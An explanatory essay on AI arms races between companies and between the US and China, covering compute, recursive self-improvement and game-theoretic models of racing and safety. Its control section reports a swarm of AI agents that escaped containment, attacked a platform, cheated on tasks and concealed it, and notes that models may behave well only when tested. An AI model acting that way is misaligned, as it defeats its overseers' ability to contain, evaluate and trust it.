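# AI arms races and the "hopium" argument that racing rests on a false belief in control

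## Who is racing, and towards what

The AI race is the competition among companies, and between the United States and China, to build ever more capable AI. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible because a rival might otherwise get ahead. The race is odd because many of the people in it say they would rather go slower, and some fear it could end in catastrophe. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among about five companies and the other between the two superpowers, and sees only financial and physical limits on either.

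### Models and chips

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose models and sells access to them. The main American ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok). Engineers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. They run enormous amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Then they have it attempt tasks, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, and adjust the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody programs the finished model's abilities by hand or can fully identify them by inspecting the numbers.

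All of this takes computing power, or "compute", which comes from hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in data centres. A company needs compute to train a model, to run experiments on how to train the next one, and to serve its customers. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the resources that go into AI and the results. Its *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) sums up a decade of experience in the phrase "scaling compute builds better models". Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

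Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the American advantage at ten to one in November 2025, counting total computing power, so the ratio depends on what one counts.

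More money cannot quickly end the shortage. Few factories can make the best chips, and they depend on a small number of advanced lithography machines. Data centres are also limited by how much electricity can be generated. Ferguson adds that there are only hundreds of elite engineers, and that the planned spending, up to $9 trillion over five years, may strain the capital markets. These bottlenecks limit the speed of the race. They also give governments a way to control it, which is why the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China.

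### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of them. (The US government now uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI of every kind, which is a different matter.)

Today's models are superhuman at some things and unreliable at others. The October *Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch's researchers gave six leading models 11 tasks from their own office, including designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Each model had its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. The best models did well at coding and data analysis, but none reliably met Epoch's standards, and they fell short on open-ended work such as designing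 an informative experiment. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, but the result gives some idea of what still separates a very capable system from AGI.

Not everyone in the race has the same goal. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for manufacturing, health care, research and government services, as well as for military uses, and are not aiming for AGI. The founders of Chinese AI companies may well be more ambitious than the policymakers.

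### AI that helps to build AI

Software was the first part of AI research that companies handed over to AI on a large scale. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, observed in June 2026 that models now wrote most of the software at the leading developers. Four years earlier, they could hardly produce one sensible line of code. A model that writes code can write code for its successor, and the repeated use of AI systems to build more capable ones is called recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that this was starting to happen across the industry and that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. He warned that the process, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

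The best outside evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic is now improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it.

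Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Readers also have to take a good deal on trust because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers", so competition already limits what outsiders can learn about how fast developers are advancing.

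How much this matters depends on whether the speed-up compounds. If progress stayed at twice the old pace, ten years' worth would take five. If each year's worth of old-pace progress instead took half as long as the one before (12 months, then 6, then 3), the total would never exceed 24 months, so in theory unlimited progress would fit into two years. In practice, chips, electricity or the time that experiments take would eventually limit the speed-up, but nobody knows at what point.

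METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation, with compounding, reaches superintelligence within a year. In September, before METR's assessment, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI had said in an interview with Lambert, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (2026), that the data OpenAI and Anthropic had published were not very strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration. METR's closer look makes it hard to doubt that AI is speeding up research now. Denain's caution about a self-sustaining process is still warranted, because about a year of faster progress is too little to distinguish a one-off gain from a compounding one.

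### Control and alignment

Control is people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system. One way to achieve it is alignment, which means giving the system goals that match what its developers or humanity intend. The other is to limit the system from outside by restricting its access, monitoring its behavior and keeping the means to shut it down. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them.

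Control can already fail in small and recoverable ways. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a contained environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were cheating on the tasks OpenAI had set them, and they concealed it. Amodei, who runs a rival company, notes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he urges every developer to act as if the incident had been its own. He worries about a more capable swarm with the same faults.

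Controlling a system more capable than its makers is an unsolved problem because of how companies build models. Training rewards behaviour that an evaluator scores highly, but an evaluator who cannot follow the work cannot tell whether it is good or only looks good. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. External limits hold only if the system cannot find a gap that their designers missed, and capable models are good at finding such gaps. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they cannot rely on that method if the first serious failure is irreversible.

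Connor Martin, a national security fellow interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, argues that if models are more capable than the people who design them, then by definition people can no longer make the models do what they want. That seems too quick, since a company's board can dismiss engineers whose work it cannot do. Whether any comparable arrangement would hold against a superintelligence depends on the system and the safeguards, not on a definition. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the odds of keeping control depend largely on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can look inside, and whether it is willing to hold the model back when something looks wrong.

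### How close the rivals are

In November 2026, Amodei estimated that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His own company is in the race, and short leads support the argument that no company can safely slow down alone, so an independent measure is useful.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scores about 152, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on November 9, 2026. At that rate of about 22 points in 11 months, Google's three-point deficit amounted to roughly six weeks of progress. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports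 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's record by November 19. These scores cover only released models, and the gaps between the companies' unreleased models could be larger or smaller.

The gap between the countries is wider and harder to measure. Epoch AI finds that American companies built every frontier model from 2023 to about the end of 2025, and that Chinese models trailed them by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. For 2026, the nearest substitute is the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI puts that gap at four months on average since January on the general index. On cybersecurity alone, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. US and British government testers examined another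 Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, in July, and it scored 32.2% on cyberattack tasks, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Some of this spread comes from how the lag is measured. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that progress is visible only in jumps, when a company releases a model. An analyst can date the trailing model by the next frontier model above it, by the next one below it, or by a smooth curve through all of them, and each method gives a different lag. The independent figures suggest a lag of about half a year, give or take several months, which agrees with the lower end of Amodei's range.

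A one-month lead is also worth more when progress is faster. If the pace has doubled, companies now make as much progress in six months as they used to make in a year. If the leader's models speed up its research, a small lead could grow by itself, which makes the lead more tempting to the company that has it and more alarming to its competitors.

### Why not slow down?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked for US support in developing the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI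 all signed. These signatories have a large say in how fast their companies go, and the companies have kept releasing stronger models.

One explanation for the race is the companies' incentives. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows alone loses customers, staff and influence while the others carry on and the danger stays much the same. Martin describes the companies' own view of their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither will slow without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. On this account, the companies could judge the risk perfectly and still race, so better evidence of the danger would not be enough to stop them. They would need an agreement that let each company check whether the others were complying.

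The other explanation is that the parties race towards AGI because they falsely believe that it will be controllable in time, a belief the physicist Max Tegmark calls "hopium". If it will not be, the winner gains nothing, and a party that understood this would have a reason to stop regardless of what its rivals did. Evidence that AGI will not be controllable in time could then achieve much of what the first explanation leaves to treaties.

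Amodei gives both kinds of reason in a single sentence of the November essay. He rejects a pause because authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is a reason about rivals, and because he believes AI can be built safely, which is a reason about control. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". To learn which reason matters more, we would have to see what a company does when it loses confidence in control and its rivals keep going. Without such a case, we can still ask what each party stands to gain by winning and lose by coming second, and how likely control would have to be for racing to make sense.

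## Which game is an AI race? Payoffs and the chance of control

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the simplest model of a race, two companies or countries each choose to race or hold back. Each party faces four possible outcomes: it races alone, it holds back alone, both race, or both hold back. How it ranks these outcomes determines which game it is playing. Three rankings matter most in arguments about AI.

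| Game | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | race alone | both hold back | both race | hold back alone |
| Stag hunt | both hold back | race alone | both race | hold back alone |
| Chicken | race alone | both hold back | hold back alone | both race |

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both parties race even though both would prefer that neither did. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but when both confess they serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

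In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each will wait for the stag if he is confident that the other will, and will otherwise go after a hare. If an AI race has these payoffs, both sides holding back is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Both sides racing is also an equilibrium.

Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other. Each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. In equilibrium, one party races and the other gives way, so each tries to make the other give way.

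Most people who call AI an arms race have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Abraham, Kavner and Moon name it in the title of their report for the research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to superintelligence is really a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. The two games require different kinds of agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by cheating on a rival that keeps its word, so an agreement needs penalties. In a stag hunt, neither party wants to cheat on such a rival, so the agreement only has to convince each party that the other is complying.

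### One table for all three games

The same stakes can produce any of the three games, depending on how likely people are to keep control of what they build. Suppose that winning the race and keeping control is worth V = 100 to a party, losing to a rival who keeps control is worth L = 10, and mutual restraint is worth C = 60. If anyone loses control, everyone gets 0. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

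The 60 means that a party with these values would be indifferent between certain mutual restraint and a gamble with a 60% chance of winning with control and a 40% chance of losing control. Someone who would refuse the gamble even with a 90% chance of winning with control has a C above 90.

Let p be the chance of control if one party races alone, and q the chance if both race. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The payoffs to the party choosing the row are then:

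| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | C = 60 | pL = 10p |
| **Race** | pV = 100p | q(V + L)/2 = 55q |

Four pairs of values for p and q give four different games.

| Chance of control | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9, q = 0.9 | 90 | 60 | 49.5 | 9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| p = 0.3, q = 0.3 | 30 | 60 | 16.5 | 3 | Stag hunt |
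| p = 0.9, q = 0.1 | 90 | 60 | 5.5 | 9 | Chicken |
| p = 0.3, q = 0.05 | 30 | 60 | 2.75 | 3 | Restraint always better |

If the chance of control is 90% no matter how many parties race, the familiar argument is correct. A party that races gets 90 instead of 60 if its rival holds back, and 49.5 instead of 9 if its rival races. So both race and get 49.5 each, though each would have gotten 60 if both had held back.

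At a 30% chance of control, a party that breaks a mutual pause lowers its payoff from 60 to 30. But a party that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, which yields 16.5 instead of 3. Mutual racing leaves both worse off than a mutual pause, and neither gains by stopping alone.

If a lone developer would probably keep control but two competing ones would probably not, the game is chicken. That could happen if competition leaves too little time for testing. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, one party has a reason to give way, but with these numbers that reason is weak. Against a rival that races, giving way yields 9 and racing yields 5.5, but giving way to a rival that would have held back forgoes 30. A party should therefore give way only if it is about 90% sure that its rival will race. Each party also has an incentive to look as committed to racing as possible so that the other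 will yield, and if both succeed in looking committed, they will both race.

At p = 0.3 and q = 0.05, a self-interested party should hold back even if its rival races. Joining the race would lower the chance that anyone keeps control by so much that the party does better by letting its rival win. Game theorists call this a harmony game because the choice that is best for each party is also best for both.

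Katja Grace has made a similar point for years, without numbers. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2026) writes that going fast is not clearly good, "even selfishly". In a 2023 Time article, she listed facts that could change the game, such as how much the danger rises when additional parties speed up (the difference between p and q in the table).

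### Where one game turns into another

A party has to make two comparisons. If its rival is holding back, it may be tempted to race, but it should hold back too as long as C is greater than pV, which means p is below C/V, or 0.6 here. If its rival is racing, fear may push it to race, and it should do so when q(V + L)/2 is greater than pL, which means q/p is above 2L/(V + L), or about 0.18.

L does not appear in the first threshold, so the prospect of coming second, however terrible, gives a party no reason to break a pause that its rival is keeping. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, makes the same observation with a slightly different table. It sets the status quo at zero and compares how bad doom would be with how good victory would be. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma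 into a stag hunt, and if it is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. In the table above, loss of control is 60 points below mutual restraint and victory is 40 points above it, a ratio of only 1.5, so these numbers favor racing more than the essay's examples do. The essay adds that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

The remaining obstacle is the fear that a rival is not keeping the pause. When p = q, a party that holds back gains 60 − 100p if its rival also holds back and loses 45p if the rival races. It should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance of the rival doing so is greater than 45p/(60 − 55p). That chance is 8% at p = 0.1, 31% at 0.3, 69% at 0.5 and 96% at 0.59. Just below the threshold, mutual restraint is an equilibrium in theory, but even weak evidence of racing, such as a suspicious satellite photograph, would end it. When control looks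 unlikely, the parties can tolerate much more doubt about each other, so even crude checks on compliance could be useful.

This is why the estimate of control matters so much to the case against a pause. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the newsletter of KU Leuven's chair in ethics and AI, grants that the prisoner's dilemma partly describes arms competitions, but objects that it relies on an unstated assumption about how bad losing control would be.

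C is also open to dispute. A reader commented under the philosophy teacher's essay that building superintelligence quickly could be the difference, for an individual leader, between dying of old age and living more or less forever. Someone who thinks this way will value mutual restraint much less. If C is 20, a 30% chance of control already produces a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 30, 20, 16.5 and 3. If C is 40 and control is 90% likely, both parties prefer mutual racing, at 49.5, to mutual restraint. This game is called deadlock, and the parties have nothing to negotiate, although everyone else may still object. The philosophy teacher replied that company chiefs might well count longer lives while most people in government do not. If so, two decision-makers could agree about the danger and still face different payoffs, and so be in different games.

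Deadlock can look like a prisoner's dilemma because racing is the better choice in both. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which unsafe development earns a player more in each round, whatever the other player does. But two unsafe players earn 2 each per round, while two safe players earn only 1 each, so the rounds by themselves are a deadlock. The only drawback of unsafe play is the risk of a setback that the winner faces at the end.

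Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, reach a related result by simulating a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones but run a risk of disaster. When the race is short and the prize is large, private and common interests conflict only if that risk lies between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are 50% faster, the range is 33% to 78%. Below 33%, the whole population is better off with unsafe development. Above 78%, developers come to choose safety through imitation, without any regulation. These percentages follow from the assumed speeds and are not estimates for AI, but the result supports the view that a dilemma exists only at some levels of risk.

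### No chance of control, and misplaced confidence in it

If p and q are both zero, every outcome in which anybody races is worth nothing. Tegmark calls this limit a "suicide race". Holding back is never worse than racing, and it is worth 60 if the rival also holds back. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because a party whose rival is racing gets zero whatever it does. But any small advantage of holding back, such as the money it saves or a few more years before the disaster, makes it the better choice whatever the rival does.

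The result is less reassuring when the chance of control is just above zero. With p = q = 0.01, racing against a racer is worth 0.55 and holding back is worth 0.1. A party that sees a 1% chance of control and expects its rival to keep racing still does slightly better by racing, unless racing brings a further loss of more than 0.45 on the same scale. The argument that nobody should race even against a racer therefore holds only if control is nearly certain to fail or racing brings such a loss.

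The loser's system may also be dangerous. Suppose both racers finish, either system could cause a catastrophe, and each developer has an independent chance p of keeping control. Then people keep control of both systems with probability q = p². The ratio q/p is now p, and once p falls below 0.18, a party should hold back whatever its rival does. The philosophy teacher's essay mentions the same possibility. Whether a second racer adds to the danger or only changes who causes it depends on whether the first superintelligence would stop any other from appearing.

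Now suppose the parties disagree about the odds, and one gives itself a 90% chance of keeping control and its rival only 10%. Racing alone is then worth 90 to that party, and holding back alone is worth 1. If both race, it expects to win half the time, so racing is worth the average of the two, 45.5. Both holding back is still worth 60, so its payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds the same view of its own chances and the other's, both will race. But if each really has a 30% chance, the game is a stag hunt, and they have given up 60 for a race worth 16.5.

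A party's confidence in its own control does more to cause a race here than its distrust of the rival. Distrust lowers the value of holding back alone from 9 to 1, but a party deciding whether to break a mutual pause considers only its own chance of control. One confident party is also enough to start a race. If one developer believes that control is 90% likely and the other believes that it is 30% likely, the confident one races regardless. The doubtful one would have held back with a rival who shared its doubts, but now racing is worth 16.5 to it and holding back is worth 3, so it races too.

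### When developers choose how careful to be

Developers partly determine the chance of control by choosing how much time to spend on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and most later work on it starts from that model. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

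A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The values of V and L in the earlier table correspond to an enmity of 0.9. A high μ means skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also makes disaster slightly more likely if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Safety is therefore lower when there are more teams or more enmity, and higher when skill matters more.

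Armstrong and colleagues then vary what the teams know. A team that knows only its own capability is careful if it is strong and cuts corners if it is weak. If all capabilities are public, the leader has to worry about the runner-up. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the runner-up must choose a safety level just under s − Δ, and it will do so if that is better than losing, which is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can go no higher than Δ/e without being overtaken. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, that limit is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

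The following chances of disaster come from putting numbers into Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. Whether it is more dangerous for them to know everyone's capabilities or only their own depends on the case. When each team knows only its own, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. If skill matters a lot, close contests are more common than contests in which every team is weak,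 so public knowledge is more dangerous. When enmity is low and skill matters less, as in the last row, public knowledge is safer.

Extra teams nearly always raise the chance of disaster. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

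This result is uncomfortable for an industry where anyone can look up how close the leaders are. However, no team in the model can decline to build, so the model describes how carefully teams race but not whether they would accept a pause. It also assumes that a team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence at any speed, the careful team's s may be lower than the model allows.

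Enmity is perhaps the easiest driver of the danger to change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a contract under which the winning company gives away part of its enormous profits, so companies have less to lose by coming second. If enmity is 0.9, the winner must donate half its profits, and the companies regard the donations as only 20% as bad as a disaster, then effective enmity falls to 0.5. For a leader who is 0.25 ahead, the chance of disaster falls from 72% to 50%. Bova and colleagues find that companies would often want to sign, especially when the race is dangerous. Enforcement is the weak point, because a company that wins such a race might be powerful enough to ignore the contract.

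### What luck, waiting and money change

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, with a parameter m, "decisiveness", that sets how reliably the higher score wins. In a two-state race, the state whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 55% of the time if m = 1 and 88% if m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

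More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by giving up some safety. Decisiveness (m) also determines when public knowledge does harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example with an enmity of 0.9, in which public knowledge is the more dangerous condition when m is above 6 and the safer one below that. When luck plays a large part, a leader with a close rival gains little by giving up safety, and a weak state that can see how far behind it is has less reason to gamble.

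It is unclear which side of that line AI is on. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one and builders know what brings progress. Frontier models fit that description, since companies have improved them for years by adding compute. If AGI needs a new idea, luck will matter more. The warning about too much information therefore applies best to a race in which companies keep improving models by adding compute.

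Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. The overall risk then rises, mainly because a state receives only part of the benefit of its own caution and so has less reason to be careful. Weak states can be an exception. If each state knows only its own capability and enmity is less than total, weak states take more care because their mistakes can now cause a disaster even when they lose. The biggest risk-takers are then moderately strong states, which are more likely to win. In the earlier result, a dangerous loser made it wise to hold back, because a party could leave the race if its own system would add to the risk. The states in this model must race, so they can only choose how careful to be, and may be tempted to leave caution to others.

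*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models a race in which states can wait. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or hold off and learn more. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. A close race is not always the most dangerous kind, because two evenly matched states can both hope to win with a version they understand. A state that is far behind gives up. The more worrying case is a state that is behind but still capable, and hostile enough to its rival to gamble on a version it does not understand. When hostility is high, the shared risk can fall if such a state catches up.

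This contradicts Armstrong's account of a leader with a close rival, again because the parties have different options in the two models. Armstrong's teams make one choice and cannot wait, so a close rival can only push them to cut corners. Which account fits depends on whether waiting makes the technology safer within the time the race allows. If it does, helping a laggard catch up might even reduce the danger, although Stafford and colleagues caution that reducing enmity may be a better remedy.

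Their other result is that making a technology safer can raise the total risk, because states then deploy versions they would otherwise have left alone. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits. Above 20%, the leader waits as well. An improvement that cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Once the technology is safe enough for everyone to deploy, further improvements reduce the total risk. At higher enmity, safety research is less likely to backfire because states are reckless to begin with. An alignment method that works fairly well could likewise raise the total risk if it persuades companies to deploy something they had been afraid to deploy.

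In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As more companies enter, each shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom when it does. Companies expect to gain from AGI only if there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

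The stag hunt in the earlier table has the same feature, even though it sounds irrational. Each company gets 16.5 if both race, far less than the 60 it gets if neither builds, but a company that leaves while the other continues gets only 3. Wioletta Dziuda explained in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit the companies "whether they're in the market or not", so they may as well try to win. In this model, a company that sees some chance of control can therefore race without any false belief in it, even while fully expecting the race to go badly.

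The critical number also affects what a government should do about money and chips. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few companies, they can also make AGI safer, because each company can put more into safety as well as speed, but when there are many, the effect on safety reverses. A limit on compute could therefore lower the risk in a crowded industry and raise it in a concentrated one. A regulator cannot tell from the model whether an industry of five large companies with several smaller ones behind them is crowded or concentrated.

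If a company can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, because they don't need to move as fast to beat a slower rival, and all of them may be better off. This result is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, in which a party still does best by racing when the other commits to holding back.

The commitment has to be binding in this model because each company divides its resources only once. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) that Armstrong's model has the same limitation. Real companies can speed up or slow down after seeing what a rival does, and they know their rivals can too.

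## How fast rivals go when they share the risk

A company that can react to its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on whether it expects them to slow down too. Three recent economic models cover how fast parties go, or when they deploy, if a catastrophe would hit all of them no matter who caused it. Their results differ on whether greater danger slows a race, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about what happens when one party waits.

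### Deploying at an expected loss

Investors who face great uncertainty usually gain by waiting, because they can still invest later, when they know more. In *The Suicide Region* (December 2025), Tan asks why the United States and China are nevertheless speeding up their work on AGI while acknowledging that it could fail catastrophically. In Tan's model, two states can each deploy AGI at any time, at a cost I, and the first deployment ends the game. With probability π the AGI is aligned and the state that deployed it gains its value V. Otherwise both states lose D. In the simplest version, the other state gains nothing even if the AGI is aligned.

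The chance of alignment, π, starts at zero and rises with the time τ that the states have spent on safety research: π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. The remaining risk, 1 − π, halves at regular intervals. If the interval is two years, the chance of alignment is 50% after two years of research and 75% after four.

Suppose two years have passed, V and D are both 100, and I is 10. A state that deploys expects 50 − 50 − 10 = −10. A state that watches its rival deploy expects −50. A state that believes its rival is about to deploy therefore expects to lose less by going first. Two more years of research would turn the expected loss of 10 into an expected gain of 40, but a state cannot get that gain if its rival will not wait.

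Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". At its lower edge, I/π (20 here), a state is indifferent between going first and coming second. At its upper edge, (I + (1 − π)D)/π (120 here), going first breaks even. Doubling D to 200 raises the upper edge to 220 and leaves the lower edge at 20. Going first is now worth −60 and coming second −100, so going first is still better by 40. D cancels out because both states bear it whichever goes first. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that holds its fire survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

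The result depends most on the assumption that if one state waits, the other deploys at once and with the same odds. Tan compares going first with coming second, but not with both states waiting. If both wait, neither has lost anything yet, so each gets 0, which is better than the −10 from going first. If each has an even chance of being first when both try to deploy, a state's payoffs are 0 if both wait, −10 if it deploys alone, −30 if both try, and −50 if it waits alone. This is a stag hunt, in which both states waiting and both trying to deploy are equilibria.

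With these payoffs, a state should deploy only if it puts the chance that its rival is about to deploy above one in three, or above three in four if D is 200. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters whenever a state thinks its rival might wait. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes too far when it applies the suicide region to Washington and Beijing and concludes that "the rational move is to ignore the risk".

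That hope may be hard to sustain, though. If both states expect deployment to become worthwhile in two years, each would want to deploy just before the other, so the expected date can keep getting earlier. An agreement to wait would therefore also have to settle what happens when the waiting ends.

The incentive to go first grows if a party thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it gives itself a 60% chance of alignment and its rival 40%. Going first is now worth 10 and coming second −60, so the advantage has grown from 40 to 70. Of that increase, 10 comes from a better chance of gaining V, and 20 comes from preventing a more dangerous rival from going first. Tan calls the 20 a "saviour premium" and the situation the "Saviour's Trap". The premium doubles if D doubles, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry. With these numbers, a party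 would go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Both parties can reason this way, although they cannot both be the safer one. Tan sees this reasoning in the explanations Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have given for building frontier AI.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not stop the race by itself, because it would only raise people's estimate of D. But a disaster could also lower their estimate of π. In the example with equal odds, going first beats coming second only while π is above I/V, which is 10%. Below that, a state has no reason to deploy even if its rival will. Evidence that control is failing could therefore end this race by pushing estimates of π below 10%, although a higher estimate of D alone could not.

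A policy can change the choice without changing π only if it affects the two parties differently. Tan considers requiring whoever deploys a system to post collateral and forfeit it if the system has no safety certificate. The collateral would have to be 2D to make the leader as careful as a planner who counted both states' losses, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe. The other option is to give the loser part of the prize. With the original numbers, a share of about 45% would have the same effect.

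### Safety as a moving threshold

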